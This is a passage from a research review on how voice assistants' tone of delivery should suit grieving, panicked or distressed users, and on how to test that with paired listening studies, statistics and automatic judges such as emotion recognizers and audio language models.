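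In *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people responded aloud to an emoji that described a happy, neutral, sad, angry or frightening experience. An automatic emotion recognizer classified most replies to the three unpleasant experiences as neutral. This is some evidence against mirroring, although the recognizer may have labeled gentle voices neutral because it could not tell them from indifferent ones.

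Patients' accounts help specify what a neutral tone should be. The breast-cancer patients in *Tailoring communications* said that a composed doctor helped them with their emotions, especially anxiety, and that regretful looks mostly did not help. They also wanted the doctor to be sincere and to treat them as individuals. According to *What can clinicians do to improve outcomes across psychiatric treatments*, patients in one study were more likely to attend their next appointment when the psychiatrist's tone had been more positive.

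Another reason for an assistant to avoid a sad voice is that a bereaved user could feel they must attend to its emotions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on the companion chatbot Replika, whose dependent users often felt that it had emotions and needs they had to attend to.

On the two emotion scales, the best target for grief is probably low arousal with valence near neutral or slightly above it. Mirroring a grieving user's tone would get the arousal right but make the valence too low, and mirroring a panicked user's tone would get both wrong. McHenry and colleagues cite an experiment in which therapists spoke more quietly, more slowly and at a lower pitch during relaxation training. Highly anxious people found these voices more relaxing than the therapists' ordinary ones, and their muscle tension fell.

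Designers have made similar choices without firm evidence. *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotion, is designed to comfort sad users and validate their sadness while answering their questions. It is meant to sound cheerful, warm and upbeat with happy users, and to answer neutral users without mentioning emotion.

### When the words and the voice disagree

Both words and tone affect how listeners judge speech. In an experiment with recorded human and synthetic voices, people heard news, film descriptions and health stories in a tone that either matched the content's emotion or clashed with it. With both kinds of voice, a happy tone made the content seem happier and a sad tone made it seem less happy. People liked the content more when the tone matched it, but they found the information more credible when the two clashed.

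The effect on liking may not extend to every kind of message. In *Developing Voices for Smart Homes* (Boye, 2007), 40 people judged how suitable messages sounded in synthetic voices with different levels of emotion, and the best level did not depend on what the message said. An experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, and household messages matter much less to a listener than a reply about a death.

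A flat voice can make listeners doubt a personal story. In *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024), synthetic voices retold people's experiences to hide the speakers' identities. One listener who did not know the voice was synthetic heard little emotion in it and concluded that the story was mostly made up. Another found the voice monotone but still understood and empathised with the speaker. An assistant's users know they are hearing a machine, so they may be less likely to take a flat tone as a sign of lying, but they could still take it as a sign of indifference.

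A good tone also does less when listeners know the speaker is a machine. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, 53 people heard emotional clips labelled as human or AI. Even when the clips were identical, people felt more trust and empathy if the label said human, and were more willing to donate or follow advice. An assistant that exactly copies a doctor's caring delivery may therefore gain less from it than the doctor does.

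There is less evidence about comprehension. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites 1998 research for the claim that synthetic prosody may take more mental effort to follow and be less satisfying when it does not fit listeners' expectations. In a randomised trial with human clinicians, people standing in for patients remembered more of a bad-news consultation when the clinician was more emotionally supportive. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also fell further after the diagnosis. Supportive communication includes words as well as tone, so the trial cannot show that a better voice alone would help a distressed user take in a helpline number.

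### The risks of a very warm voice

A voice that comforts people may also make them less critical. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a text chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Some people had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. People with the warm chatbot were more likely to agree with its wrong answers, even though they could check them online. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, found no significant effect of a chatbot's warmth on trust. Both experiments tested warmth in text, so the results apply to voices only by analogy.

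In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people listen to a female Mandarin synthesizer speaking in several manners. An authoritative voice raised the share of people who chose an answer from 23% to 77%, and in a shopping task it raised the choice of a product from 3% to 62%. Friendly and emotional voices tended to influence people most at moderate strength, and people often didn't notice the manipulation. The sample was small, but effects this large are a reason to worry about voices that sound expert as well as those that sound kind. An assistant that gives medical or legal information to someone in distress should not sound more certain than its answer warrants.

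The best evidence on dependence is the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some used a neutral, professional voice, and some used a more emotionally engaging one. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The difference in dependence was larger for the engaging voice (a coefficient of −0.11, compared with −0.07 for the neutral one).

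Adjusting for time spent does not settle the matter, because a voice can affect how long people talk, and the adjustment leaves out any harm it does by keeping them talking. The engaging-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.6 and the text group 4.4, and people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic.

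Among heavier users, the neutral, detached voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than text. The instructions for the two voices changed their wording as well as their delivery, so the trial cannot separate the effects of tone and content.

None of these experiments recruited people in crisis, so they cannot show how often an assistant's tone of voice harms such people. The AXONS assistant misjudged a sarcastic user by replying cheerfully, but the fault was in its words. Builders of assistants for crisis use have to treat harm from vocal delivery as a plausible risk of unknown size.

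### Differences between languages and people

Almost all the numerical evidence on caring delivery comes from English speakers. *Formality in psychotherapy* explains that English relies heavily on intonation to express attitude, while languages such as Cantonese, Japanese and Mandarin make more use of particles, short words that convey the speaker's attitude. Particles are part of the text, so a context-blind synthesizer receives them. Its guesses about tone might therefore do less damage in Japanese than in English, but that needs testing. Builders should ask native listeners before reusing a pitch or speed setting from one language in another.

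Listeners who share a language can disagree too. When Sanjeewa and colleagues added a rater from another cultural background who had no training in psychology, their models predicted empathy even worse, although the larger sample also included counsellors who were not women. Most of the breast-cancer patients were satisfied with a non-verbal sign of sympathy, but some wanted doctors to express it openly. A user who asks the assistant to stop sounding so soft should get a plainer voice, whatever the average listener prefers.

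### Targets for five situations

The targets below are changes from a voice's everyday delivery, because a setting that slows one voice to a gentle pace may make another drag. None of the evidence is strong. "Moderate" means several studies of people point the same way and at least one test of a synthetic voice is broadly consistent with them. "Weak" means the target rests mostly on indirect or very limited evidence.

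| Situation | Aim for | Avoid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | About 15% slower, pitch no more than a semitone or so lower, soft but clear, with long silences allowed | Brightness, haste, a mournful or mumbling voice | Moderate. McHenry and colleagues for clinicians; Homma and colleagues for a synthetic voice, but about sleeplessness |
| Suicidal disclosure | Calm, unhurried and attentive, with steady loudness and every word of safety information easy to hear | Alarm, cheerfulness, detachment, a near-whisper | Weak. Sanjeewa and colleagues studied real helpline calls, but the voice predicted empathy poorly |
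| Panic | Slower, lower and quieter than usual, in short phrases with clear pauses | Matching the user's speed or pitch, urgency | Weak. One experiment with anxious people in relaxation training, plus cancer patients' accounts of composed doctors |
| Anger at the service | Even and attentive, at close to normal speed, with little added warmth | Cheerfulness, answering anger with anger, syrupy sympathy | Weak. Ma and colleagues found mostly neutral replies, but to someone angry about a betrayal |
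| Good news | Somewhat brighter and livelier, with more varied pitch | Solemnity, flatness, more excitement than the user shows | Weak. Listeners liked matched voices more, in human and synthetic speech, but the content was news, films and health stories |

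## Testing whether the voice fits the conversation

A builder can often tell that a voice is context-blind by reading what the assistant sends to the synthesizer. The builder needs to test the voice on listeners if the synthesizer receives information about the conversation, or if the builder wants to know how badly a context-blind voice performs.

### Read the request before listening

The test starts with two conversations that end in the same reply, such as the ones about the sister and the pizza. The tester logs the complete request sent to the synthesizer in each. If the text, voice and settings match, any difference between the two clips is due to chance. A fixed style instruction such as "speak warmly" may make every reply warmer, but it doesn't help the voice fit the conversation, because it applies equally to the pizza customer and the grieving user.

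Some optional fields for context supply little of it. ElevenLabs' *Stream speech* reference, for example, describes a field that takes the identifiers of up to three earlier clips and overrides the field for preceding text if a request contains both. If a developer fills these fields with the assistant's earlier sentences, the synthesizer still receives nothing that the user said. Whether the connection keeps earlier turns is also worth checking, because the voice could then depend on them even if the latest request doesn't include them.

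Including the conversation in the request to the synthesizer means the voice can respond to it, but doesn't show that it will. In *Knowing What to Stress*, Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026) gave synthesizers the preceding context either as text before the sentence or as part of an instruction. Neither method clearly improved their choice of which word to stress.

### Pairs of dialogues with the same last line

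CAST, a benchmark by Turetzky and colleagues, is a good model for a listening test. Each of its 113 pairs puts one sentence in two contexts that call for stress on different words. "She published the essay in the winter issue" needs stress on "winter" if someone has just said it ran in the spring, and on "published" if someone believed she had sent a draft. Because the words are identical, a voice can reliably stress the right word in both contexts only by using the context.

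The same design works for tone. These examples are invented:

| Final reply | One conversation | The other conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm here. Take all the time you need." | The user's sister has died | The user is choosing a pizza topping |
| "Tell me what happened." | The user says the police have just left | The user says she got the job |
| "That's a lot to take in." | The user's husband has moved out | The user is expecting twins and is delighted |
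| "I can stay on the line." | The user doesn't feel safe alone | The user is looking for an order number |

A pair should count as correct only if the voice suits both conversations. Suppose a context-blind voice speaks a line gently with probability q and brightly otherwise, and that a gentle delivery suits only the sad conversation and a bright one suits only the other. The voice gets the sad conversation right with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, so it averages 50% whatever q is. It gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. With the 80:20 mix from the earlier invented example, it gets both right 16% of the time, and a voice that is always cheerful never does.

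In CAST, Kokoro, a conventional synthesizer that received no context, stressed the intended word in 38.1% of cases but never got both sides of a pair right.

The 25% limit fails if one delivery suits both conversations, as a neutral voice sometimes will. This can be checked by having an actor record the reply once for each conversation, then playing some of the recordings after the wrong conversation. If listeners are just as happy with the swapped recordings, the two conversations are too similar to reveal a fault and need rewriting.

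Each reply also needs several renderings, because a synthesizer that samples its output may get one right by luck. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* used three per sentence in its listening tests. Builders should keep the bad renderings in the test, since users will hear bad ones too.

### Why listeners need the preceding turns

In February 2025 Sesame published a listening study that shows what a test can miss when it leaves out the conversation. Iribe and Kumar describe two comparisons between human recordings from Expresso, a dataset of expressive speech, and clips generated by Sesame's speech model, which takes the conversation's history as input. Eighty paid raters each judged about 15 examples, comparing a generated clip with the human one on a seven-point scale.

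In the first comparison, raters heard the two clips alone and chose the one that felt more like human speech. They had no clear preference. In the second, they also received the previous 90 seconds of the conversation, as audio and text, and chose the more appropriate continuation. They consistently preferred the human clip. A company that ran only the first comparison could have concluded that its voice was as good as a person's.

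The study doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the question also changed from humanness to appropriateness, which may explain some of the shift. The human clip was also the original continuation of the conversation, so it may have matched the earlier audio in recording quality as well as in tone. Sesame tested its own model, showed the win rates only in a chart, and gave no separate result for sad conversations. Because the model could use the conversation history, the study doesn't measure how far a context-blind synthesizer would fall short.

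Latorre, Yanagisawa and colleagues altered how much the pitch varied in several sentences (*Speech intonation for TTS*, 2014). Listeners could identify the unaltered version when they had the original as a reference, but they didn't always prefer it. Without context, a listener's choice of intonation may be mostly personal taste.

The audio played before a reply can change its score. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019), synthetic replies averaged 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 on their own and 4.3 to 4.4 after the preceding turn of the dialogue. Scores were lower when that turn was a human recording, apparently because listeners compared the reply with it. Since the assistant will be replying to people, the user's turns in the test should be human recordings, and the same recordings should precede every version of the voice.

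### What to ask the listeners

*PromptTTSD* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2027) provides a five-point scale for contextual appropriateness. Listeners receive the dialogue, the line and one spoken version of the line. They judge whether the emotion, prosody, energy, speed and manner suit the dialogue and the speaker's intended state. The right-hand column below adds invented examples for the grieving user.

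| Score | Meaning | "I'm here. Take all the time you need." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly conflicts with the dialogue | Bright and brisk, as if to the pizza customer |
| 2 | Major mismatches | Hurried and businesslike |
| 3 | Generally plausible, with noticeable mismatches or too little expression | Polite but rather indifferent |
| 4 | Fits well, with only minor nuances missing | Gentle, but with no pause after "here" |
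| 5 | Convincing and fully consistent with the dialogue | Soft, clear and unhurried |

A score of 3 could mean that the voice was slightly wrong or that it was flat, and those faults need different fixes. Listeners should also mark the fault on a list, such as too cheerful, too flat, too mournful, too fast or alarmed. The top score requires convincing emotion, so listeners might favor a theatrical voice. The instructions should state that a restrained delivery can also score 5.

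Such ratings are noisy. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, all in Chinese, four versions averaged between 2.86 and 3.52, while individual ratings had standard deviations of about 1. The largest gain, from 3.06 to 3.52, came from giving their synthesizer a style description for each line.

The question for listeners should cover only the delivery. In *Sympatheia*, 20 raters heard a user's query and then seven assistants' replies in random order. They rated whether each reply fitted the user's emotion and whether it properly addressed and validated that emotion. This is sensible for comparing whole assistants, but a kind but poorly delivered sentence could still score well. The paired test uses the same words on both sides, so listeners can attend to how the assistant speaks them.

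*AEQ-Bench* (2026) asks how supportive a response sounds, and describes a good one as warm, calm and patient. Its annotators agreed closely (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The question suits crisis conversations, but a suitably excited reply to good news would score lower. *ES4R* (2026) asks which of two clips conveys an emotion that better matches the context, and allows a tie.

Listeners may disagree more about emotion than about other aspects of prosody. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) created several kinds of faulty clips, including some where a tag forced an emotion that clashed with the text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 for emotional fit, 0.66 for stress, 0.71 for speed and 0.73 for the placement of phrase boundaries. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the result is a reason to have several people judge each clip.

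For long replies, listeners should also mark where in the utterance the prosody goes wrong, as they do in *Location, Location* (2021). This would help with streamed replies, whose tone may change between sentences.

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to control for differences in volume, which affect ratings of naturalness. But softness is part of a caring delivery, and setting every clip to the same volume would remove it. It is better to match the average volume of each system across all its clips and keep the differences between its clips. Cooper and colleagues also warn that listeners may prefer one speaker to another. Using the same voice throughout, where possible, avoids this.

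The listeners should suit the purpose as well. For a crisis assistant, that means native speakers of the language and, ideally, some people with helpline experience.

### How many judgments

Suppose a builder adds a style instruction and asks listeners which version, old or new, better fits the conversation. If the instruction makes no difference, the new version should win half the time. The builder wants to be able to detect a true preference of 65%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the American standards institute, gives the formula:

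N ≥ ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ)²

Here p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.65, and δ is the difference between them, 0.15. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives 80% power (the chance of detecting the preference if it exists). The numerator is 0.98 + 0.40, so N is about 85. A correction for judgments coming in whole numbers raises N to 92. Before the correction, a 60% preference needs 194 judgments and a 55% preference needs 783.

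These figures assume that every judgment is independent, which would require a new listener and a new dialogue each time. In practice, several listeners judge the same dialogue, and some dialogues favour one version for reasons specific to those dialogues. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a multiplier for grouped data, 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here, m is the number of judgments per dialogue, and ρ measures how similar the judgments of the same dialogue are.

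If ρ is 0.1, a test with 20 dialogues needs 7 listeners per dialogue, or 140 judgments. With 10 dialogues, it needs 51 listeners per dialogue, or 510 judgments. With 8 dialogues, no number of listeners is enough, because the equivalent number of independent judgments cannot exceed 8/0.1, or 80. The 0.1 is only a guess, so builders should estimate ρ from a pilot test. Judgments by the same person are also related, and a statistical model that includes both listeners and dialogues can allow for this.

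Advice based on other kinds of speech test puts more weight on the number of listeners. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) found that in small Hindi tests, with fewer than about 40 listeners and 40 utterances, adding listeners did more to stabilise the ranking of systems than adding utterances. Based on naturalness ratings from 2013, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments for each mean opinion score (MOS), and considerably more for online tests. Tone in emotional conversations probably varies more from one dialogue to the next, so a test of it should use more than a few dialogues.

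Cooper and colleagues recommend analyzing preferences with a binomial test or similar, and scores from 1 to 5 with a rank-based test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They warn against comparing mean opinion scores from separate tests. They also advise caution about treating two systems as equivalent when a test finds no significant difference, since a small test would often miss a real difference.

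### Rare but severe failures

An average score can favour the more dangerous voice. For example, one voice might score 4.2 on 95% of replies to bereaved users but sound delighted on the other 5% and score 1. Its average would be 4.04, which beats a duller voice that never sounds delighted and scores 4.0 every time.

The builder should therefore count severe failures separately, using a definition written down before the test. One option is to have at least five listeners rate each clip, and call it a severe failure if most of them give it a 1, or tick "too cheerful" in a conversation about death or suicide. The report should give the number of failures and clips, with a confidence interval, for each kind of conversation. If only one conversation in a hundred is about bereavement, a combined rate would show almost nothing about failures in those conversations.

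*Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measures a different kind of failure, in which a synthesizer goes silent, stops early or speaks the wrong words. One model failed on 5.8% of 360 clips of ordinary prose, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 8.7%. When a speech recognizer chose the better of two attempts, no failures were observed, which the paper reports as a rate of up to 0.8%.

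That upper limit comes from the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials in which no one suffers a particular harm. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. If a test of 60 clips finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clips with no failures. Repeated renderings of one reply provide less evidence than the same number of different replies.

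Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If failures are independent, 18% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. Having five people rate hundreds of clips is expensive, so a builder might have one or two listeners screen every clip and send any that seem even slightly doubtful to the full panel. Automated scoring could help with screening if it proves reliable enough.

### Finding the part at fault

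When a test turns up a bad reply, the builder can find the cause by replacing the parts of the chain, one at a time, with versions that a person has made or checked. Each replacement stays in place when the next is added, because a reply with two faults may still sound bad after only one is fixed.

| Replacement | What an improvement points to |
|---|---|
| A corrected transcript, with a note of how the user sounded | The assistant misheard the user's words or emotion |
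| A reply written by a person | The language model's wording was unsuitable |
| A correct style instruction, with the same words and voice | The instruction was missing or wrong |
| A human reading of the same words | The synthesizer failed to carry out the instruction |

The first two replacements change the words, so raters should compare the text of those replies before anyone listens to them. The synthesizer should speak the reply several times after each replacement, because a single clip may sound better by chance.

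For the grieving user, the transcript and the reply were already right, so the first two replacements would change little. If adding an instruction to speak softly and slowly then produced a suitable voice, the problem was that the synthesizer had not been given one. If the voice stayed brisk but an actor's reading sounded right, the synthesizer had failed to follow the instruction. If the actor's reading also sounded wrong, the builder should recheck the wording, the intended tone or the choice of listeners.

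Listeners may prefer the actor simply because the actor is human. To check, the builder can include a second human recording, read in a deliberately unsuitable tone. If that recording also scores well, listeners are giving high scores for sounding human.

Yang and colleagues separately test whether a synthesizer followed the target description. Listeners read the description, hear two clips and rate which one matches it better on a scale from −2 to +2. They don't need to know the conversation. If a clip matches its description well but fits the dialogue badly, that suggests the description was bad.

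No published study appears to have made all four replacements for emotional tone, but several have made some of them for other purposes. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) tested an agent that has to choose the right software tool for a spoken request. It chose correctly 86.9% of the time with transcripts from the recognizer Whisper and 91.3% of the time with correct transcripts, so better recognition could fix only about a third of the errors. *Hear2Act* (2026) runs the same scenario with and without an explicit statement of the user's state. It also checks that the intended vocal cue is present in the synthetic speech used for the user's part. Builders who test with synthetic users need the same check, because otherwise they may blame the assistant for missing a cue that was never audible.

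Turetzky and colleagues come closest to the full procedure, but they tested stress rather than emotion. Given the context, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the correct word to stress in both members of 76.1% of pairs. Synthesizers given the same context got between 0 and 3.5% of pairs right. Two of them reached 10.6% and 11.5% when they were told which word to stress. The missing instruction therefore explains part of the failure, but most of it remained after the instruction was supplied.

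It is uncertain how much of the remainder was due to the synthesizers, because the program that judged which words they stressed agreed only modestly with human listeners (0.32, where 1 is perfect). The listeners agreed with one another about equally poorly. Human recordings of the same pairs would have shown how high a score the program could give to speech with the right stress, but CAST contains none.

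## Scoring tone automatically

A listening test with hundreds of judgments is too slow to repeat for every small change to an assistant. Software can do part of the work, but the automatic checks that many teams already run on replies cover only the words.

### Safety checks that read the transcript

A safety classifier is a program that checks a reply and blocks it if it contains, for example, a threat or dangerous advice. In a cascaded pipeline, it usually checks the language model's text before the synthesizer speaks it, as in the approval step that OpenAI recommends. Speech from speech-native models is often checked as text too. In 2024, OpenAI ran its moderation classifier over transcripts of GPT-4o's audio input and output, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. The toolkit in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*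 also checks the transcript of the agent's reply and can cut the reply off partway through.

A condolence has the same transcript whether it is spoken gleefully or gently, so a classifier given only the transcript must score both clips the same. Using a larger classifier or giving it the text of the whole conversation would not help, because the text doesn't record how the condolence was spoken.

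If the assistant sends a style instruction with its reply, a text check can catch instructions that would produce the wrong tone. For example, a simple rule can reject "excited" in a conversation about a death. But the rule checks only the instruction, and the synthesizer may not follow it.

The obvious remedy is to give the classifier the audio. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, rewriting and re-voicing one turn in each version. They asked language models that accept audio to rate the safety of each dialogue from the transcript, the audio or both. The audio carried evidence that the words lacked, but adding it to the transcript did not always help and sometimes interfered. Every unsafe turn had unsafe words, so the results provide little evidence about cases like gleeful condolences, where only the tone is wrong.

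### Can machines hear a wrong emotion?

*Beyond Naturalness*, from the software company ServiceNow, tests this more directly. Three professional linguists labelled each of the 860 synthetic speech clips in its dataset as faulty or not on ten dimensions. Two dimensions concern single words: correct sounds and stress on the right syllable. Four concern the sentence: intonation, emphasis, phrase boundaries and speed. The rest are emotional fit, expressiveness, whether the voice keeps sounding like the same person, and whether a human could have made the sound.

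The team added most of the faults deliberately. They stretched clips to change the speed, inserted glitches, and put commas in the wrong places. To produce the wrong emotion, they gave a synthesizer a sentence with a clashing tag, such as "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" with the tag "euphoric". A clip counted as faulty only if most of the linguists heard the fault. The final set has equal numbers of good and faulty clips for each dimension, which left 46 clips for emotion.

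The team then ran two kinds of automatic scorer on the clips. A MOS predictor is a neural network trained to estimate the mean opinion score that listeners would give. Four such predictors produced eight scores, none of which correlated significantly with the linguists' labels for emotion. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet one of the same scores was higher for a clean clip than for a glitchy one 92% of the time. A builder who chooses between two releases by predicted MOS is therefore mostly choosing the cleaner audio, which may still deliver a condolence in a gleeful tone.

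The other kind of scorer was the audio judge, a language model that accepts audio and rates it in place of a listener. Four judges heard every clip under four different prompts, with and without the intended text. Each judge answered three times and the majority counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of them on emotion:

| What the prompt asked for | Correlation, with the text | Correlation, without it |
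|---|---|---|
| Overall naturalness | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| One overall score, after a description of all ten dimensions | 0.396 | 0.099 |
| Ten separate scores in one answer | 0.309 | 0.149 |
| Emotional fit and nothing else | 0.459 | 0.303 |

The three highest figures with the text are statistically significant, as is the 0.303 without it. No other judge reached significance on emotion under any prompt. When asked only about emotion, Step-Audio 2 Mini scored all clips identically, both with and without the text, and Qwen3-Omni did so with the text. So builders who use an audio judge to score emotion should ask it only about emotion, supply the text, and check that its scores vary between clips.

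### What a correlation of 0.459 means in practice

For yes-or-no answers, if half the clips are faulty and the judge flags half of all clips, this correlation equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of clips the judge classifies correctly. A correlation of 0.459 would then mean the judge is right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In practice, far fewer than half of clips have the wrong emotion. Suppose 20 in 1,000 do. A judge that is right 73% of the time on both good and bad clips catches about 15 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 27% of the 980 good clips, or about 265, so only about one flagged clip in 19 is bad. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a program that approved every clip would be right 98% of the time.

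The 73% also assumes that the judge flags as many clips as it should, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cannot have done so. With 23 good and 23 faulty clips, only four results round to a correlation of 0.459. Applied to the same 1,000 clips, they give very different judges:

| Result on the 46 clips | Bad clips caught, of 20 | Good clips flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 faulty clips caught, no false alarms | 7 | 0 |
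| 10 caught, 1 false alarm | 9 | 43 |
| 22 caught, 13 false alarms | 19 | 554 |
| All 23 caught, 15 false alarms | 20 | 639 |

The lenient results in the top two rows are more likely, because the judges in this study that stopped distinguishing between clips tended to give every clip full marks. A lenient judge would miss more than half of the bad clips. Its false alarms might also be more common than the top row implies, since zero false alarms in 23 good clips is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, or about 120 clips in 980.

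A team couldn't rely on any of these judges alone to approve a release, but it could use them to help choose which clips people should listen to. In the even-handed case, the 280 or so flagged clips include 15 of the 20 bad ones, while 280 clips chosen at random would include five or six.

Even this may be optimistic. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.63. The correlation is also the best result from 32 combinations of judge, prompt and text, and the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. The planted faults were meant to be obvious, so natural ones may be harder to hear.

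Some of the error comes from the human labels, though. The linguists agreed only moderately about emotion, and they heard nothing wrong in 18 of the 39 clips the team had designed to sound wrong. When the team kept only the clips on which all three linguists agreed, Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation under the naturalness prompt rose from 0.255 to 0.412.

For voice assistants, the larger gap is that every clip was a single sentence without surrounding dialogue. The mood is clear from the words of the sentence about the dog, but not from those of "Take all the time you need." An audio judge given only that second sentence and its clip would lack the same context as the synthesizer. The judge needs the conversation too, and *Beyond Naturalness* does not test how well a judge would use it.

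### Emotion recognizers and synthetic voices

A cheaper option is a speech emotion recognizer, a classifier that labels audio with an emotion such as "sad". Developers already use recognizers to score synthesizers and to reward them during training. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* that recognizers are unreliable for these purposes.

Researchers trained emotion2vec, a widely used emotion recognizer, on human recordings. It correctly classified 99.6% of the human test clips in TESS, a collection in which people read the same sentences with different emotions. The researchers transcribed those recordings and used speech models to generate speech with the same words and emotions. Annotators removed any generated clip whose emotion was unclear to them. The recognizer correctly classified 15.3% of the remaining clips, about the rate expected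 from guessing randomly among seven emotions. It labeled no happy, sad or neutral clips correctly.

Better synthesizers reduced the problem but did not remove it. The recognizer was right 46% of the time on TESS sentences spoken by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS.

To find the cause, Ge and colleagues tested the stages of CosyVoice 2 (speech tokens, flow matching and vocoder) one by one. The recognizer's accuracy was 83.9% on the original recordings, 82.4% after the vocoder rebuilt them from their spectrograms, and 84.1% after flow matching and the vocoder rebuilt them from their own speech tokens. When CosyVoice 2 had to predict the tokens from text, accuracy fell to 34.6%, even with the original recording as the reference clip. Removing the clips in which people could not hear the emotion raised accuracy to about 50%. So part of the fall came from the synthesizer failing to express the emotion,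 and the rest came from the recognizer misclassifying emotion that people could hear.

The recognizer's internal representation of a clip also contains more information about the speech's source than about its emotion. A simple classifier using that representation could tell human from synthetic speech 99.8% of the time but identify the emotion only 60% of the time. A builder who compares two synthesizers by their recognizer scores may therefore learn mainly which one sounds more like the recognizer's training data. The valence recognizer in the test by Luo and colleagues, whose scores hardly differed between calm and frustrated clips, may have had the same weakness.

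Retraining a recognizer helps only on speech similar to its training data. After training on synthetic speech, emotion2vec was right on 91.8% of the synthetic TESS clips and 15.0% of the human ones. A version trained on both synthetic and human speech averaged 89% on synthesizers in its training data, but only 49% on others. A team that keeps one synthesizer and one voice could train its own recognizer on human-labelled clips, but would have to retest it whenever the synthesizer changed.

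Audio judges have a different weakness in that they seem to infer emotion from the words more than the voice. Ge and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio to name the emotion in human recordings. The two models averaged 73.3% on collections where the words usually indicate the emotion, but 19.6% on those where the same words occur with different emotions. Prompting them to attend to the voice made no difference. A judge like this would probably label a gleeful condolence "sad" because its words are sad. It would also find nothing wrong with the euphoric sentence about the dog, which may be why some judges gave all 46 clips the same score.

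A builder can test for this weakness in an afternoon. An actor records a few dozen lines, each once gently and once gleefully, and the judge scores both versions of each line after the same sad conversation. If the gentle and gleeful scores do not differ across the set, the judge is scoring the words and ignoring the tone of voice.

### Measuring pitch and pace

Software can measure pitch, speed and pauses in human or synthetic speech without emotion labels. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) provide human values for comparison in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They analysed more than 4,000 hours of English conversation between pairs of people. For each speaker, they computed the average pitch (F0) and how much it varied, the speaking rate with and without pauses, the share of time spent pausing, and the average pause length. Their procedure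 takes the same measurements from an assistant's speech and flags any value below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the human values.

If the range suits the speaker, the procedure should flag about 10% of ordinary human speech. A single range for everybody flagged 21% of calm, low-arousal speakers for how much their pitch varied, while a range built from other low-arousal speakers flagged 10%. A builder who used the single range would therefore penalise the quiet, even delivery that suits a grieving user.

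The range used to score a reply should depend on the conversation, so that every reply to a bereaved user is compared with the low-arousal range, however it sounds. Hallur and colleagues estimated arousal from the audio with a trained model. If a builder does the same with the assistant's clip, an excited condolence will be compared with excited human speech and may pass. Using the conversation also avoids relying on an emotion recognizer for synthetic speech.

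Human ranges are too wide to detect most unsuitable deliveries. The middle half of speakers talked at 156 to 196 words per minute. The cancer clinicians in the study by McHenry and colleagues would look normal on that scale at both their everyday pace and their gentler one. Their change in pitch would be just as hard to detect, because one semitone below 200 Hz is 189 Hz, a small difference compared with the variation between speakers. The ranges can flag a voice that talks far too fast, speaks in a monotone or never pauses. Hallur and colleagues did not test any assistants or compare the flags with listeners' ratings, and they describe the method as a complement to human judgment.

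Comparing the two versions within each pair is more sensitive. The builder can use the paired dialogues from the listening test to measure how much speed and pitch change between the two versions of a sentence, then compare those changes with the targets for bereavement. One pair is not enough, because the eight words of the example last only about three seconds, while Hallur and colleagues measured pace only in stretches of speech longer than 12 seconds. Averages over many pairs and several renderings vary less.

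Even the right averages do not prove that a voice sounds kind, because these measurements cannot separate a gentle voice from a mournful one.

### A judge trained on a rubric

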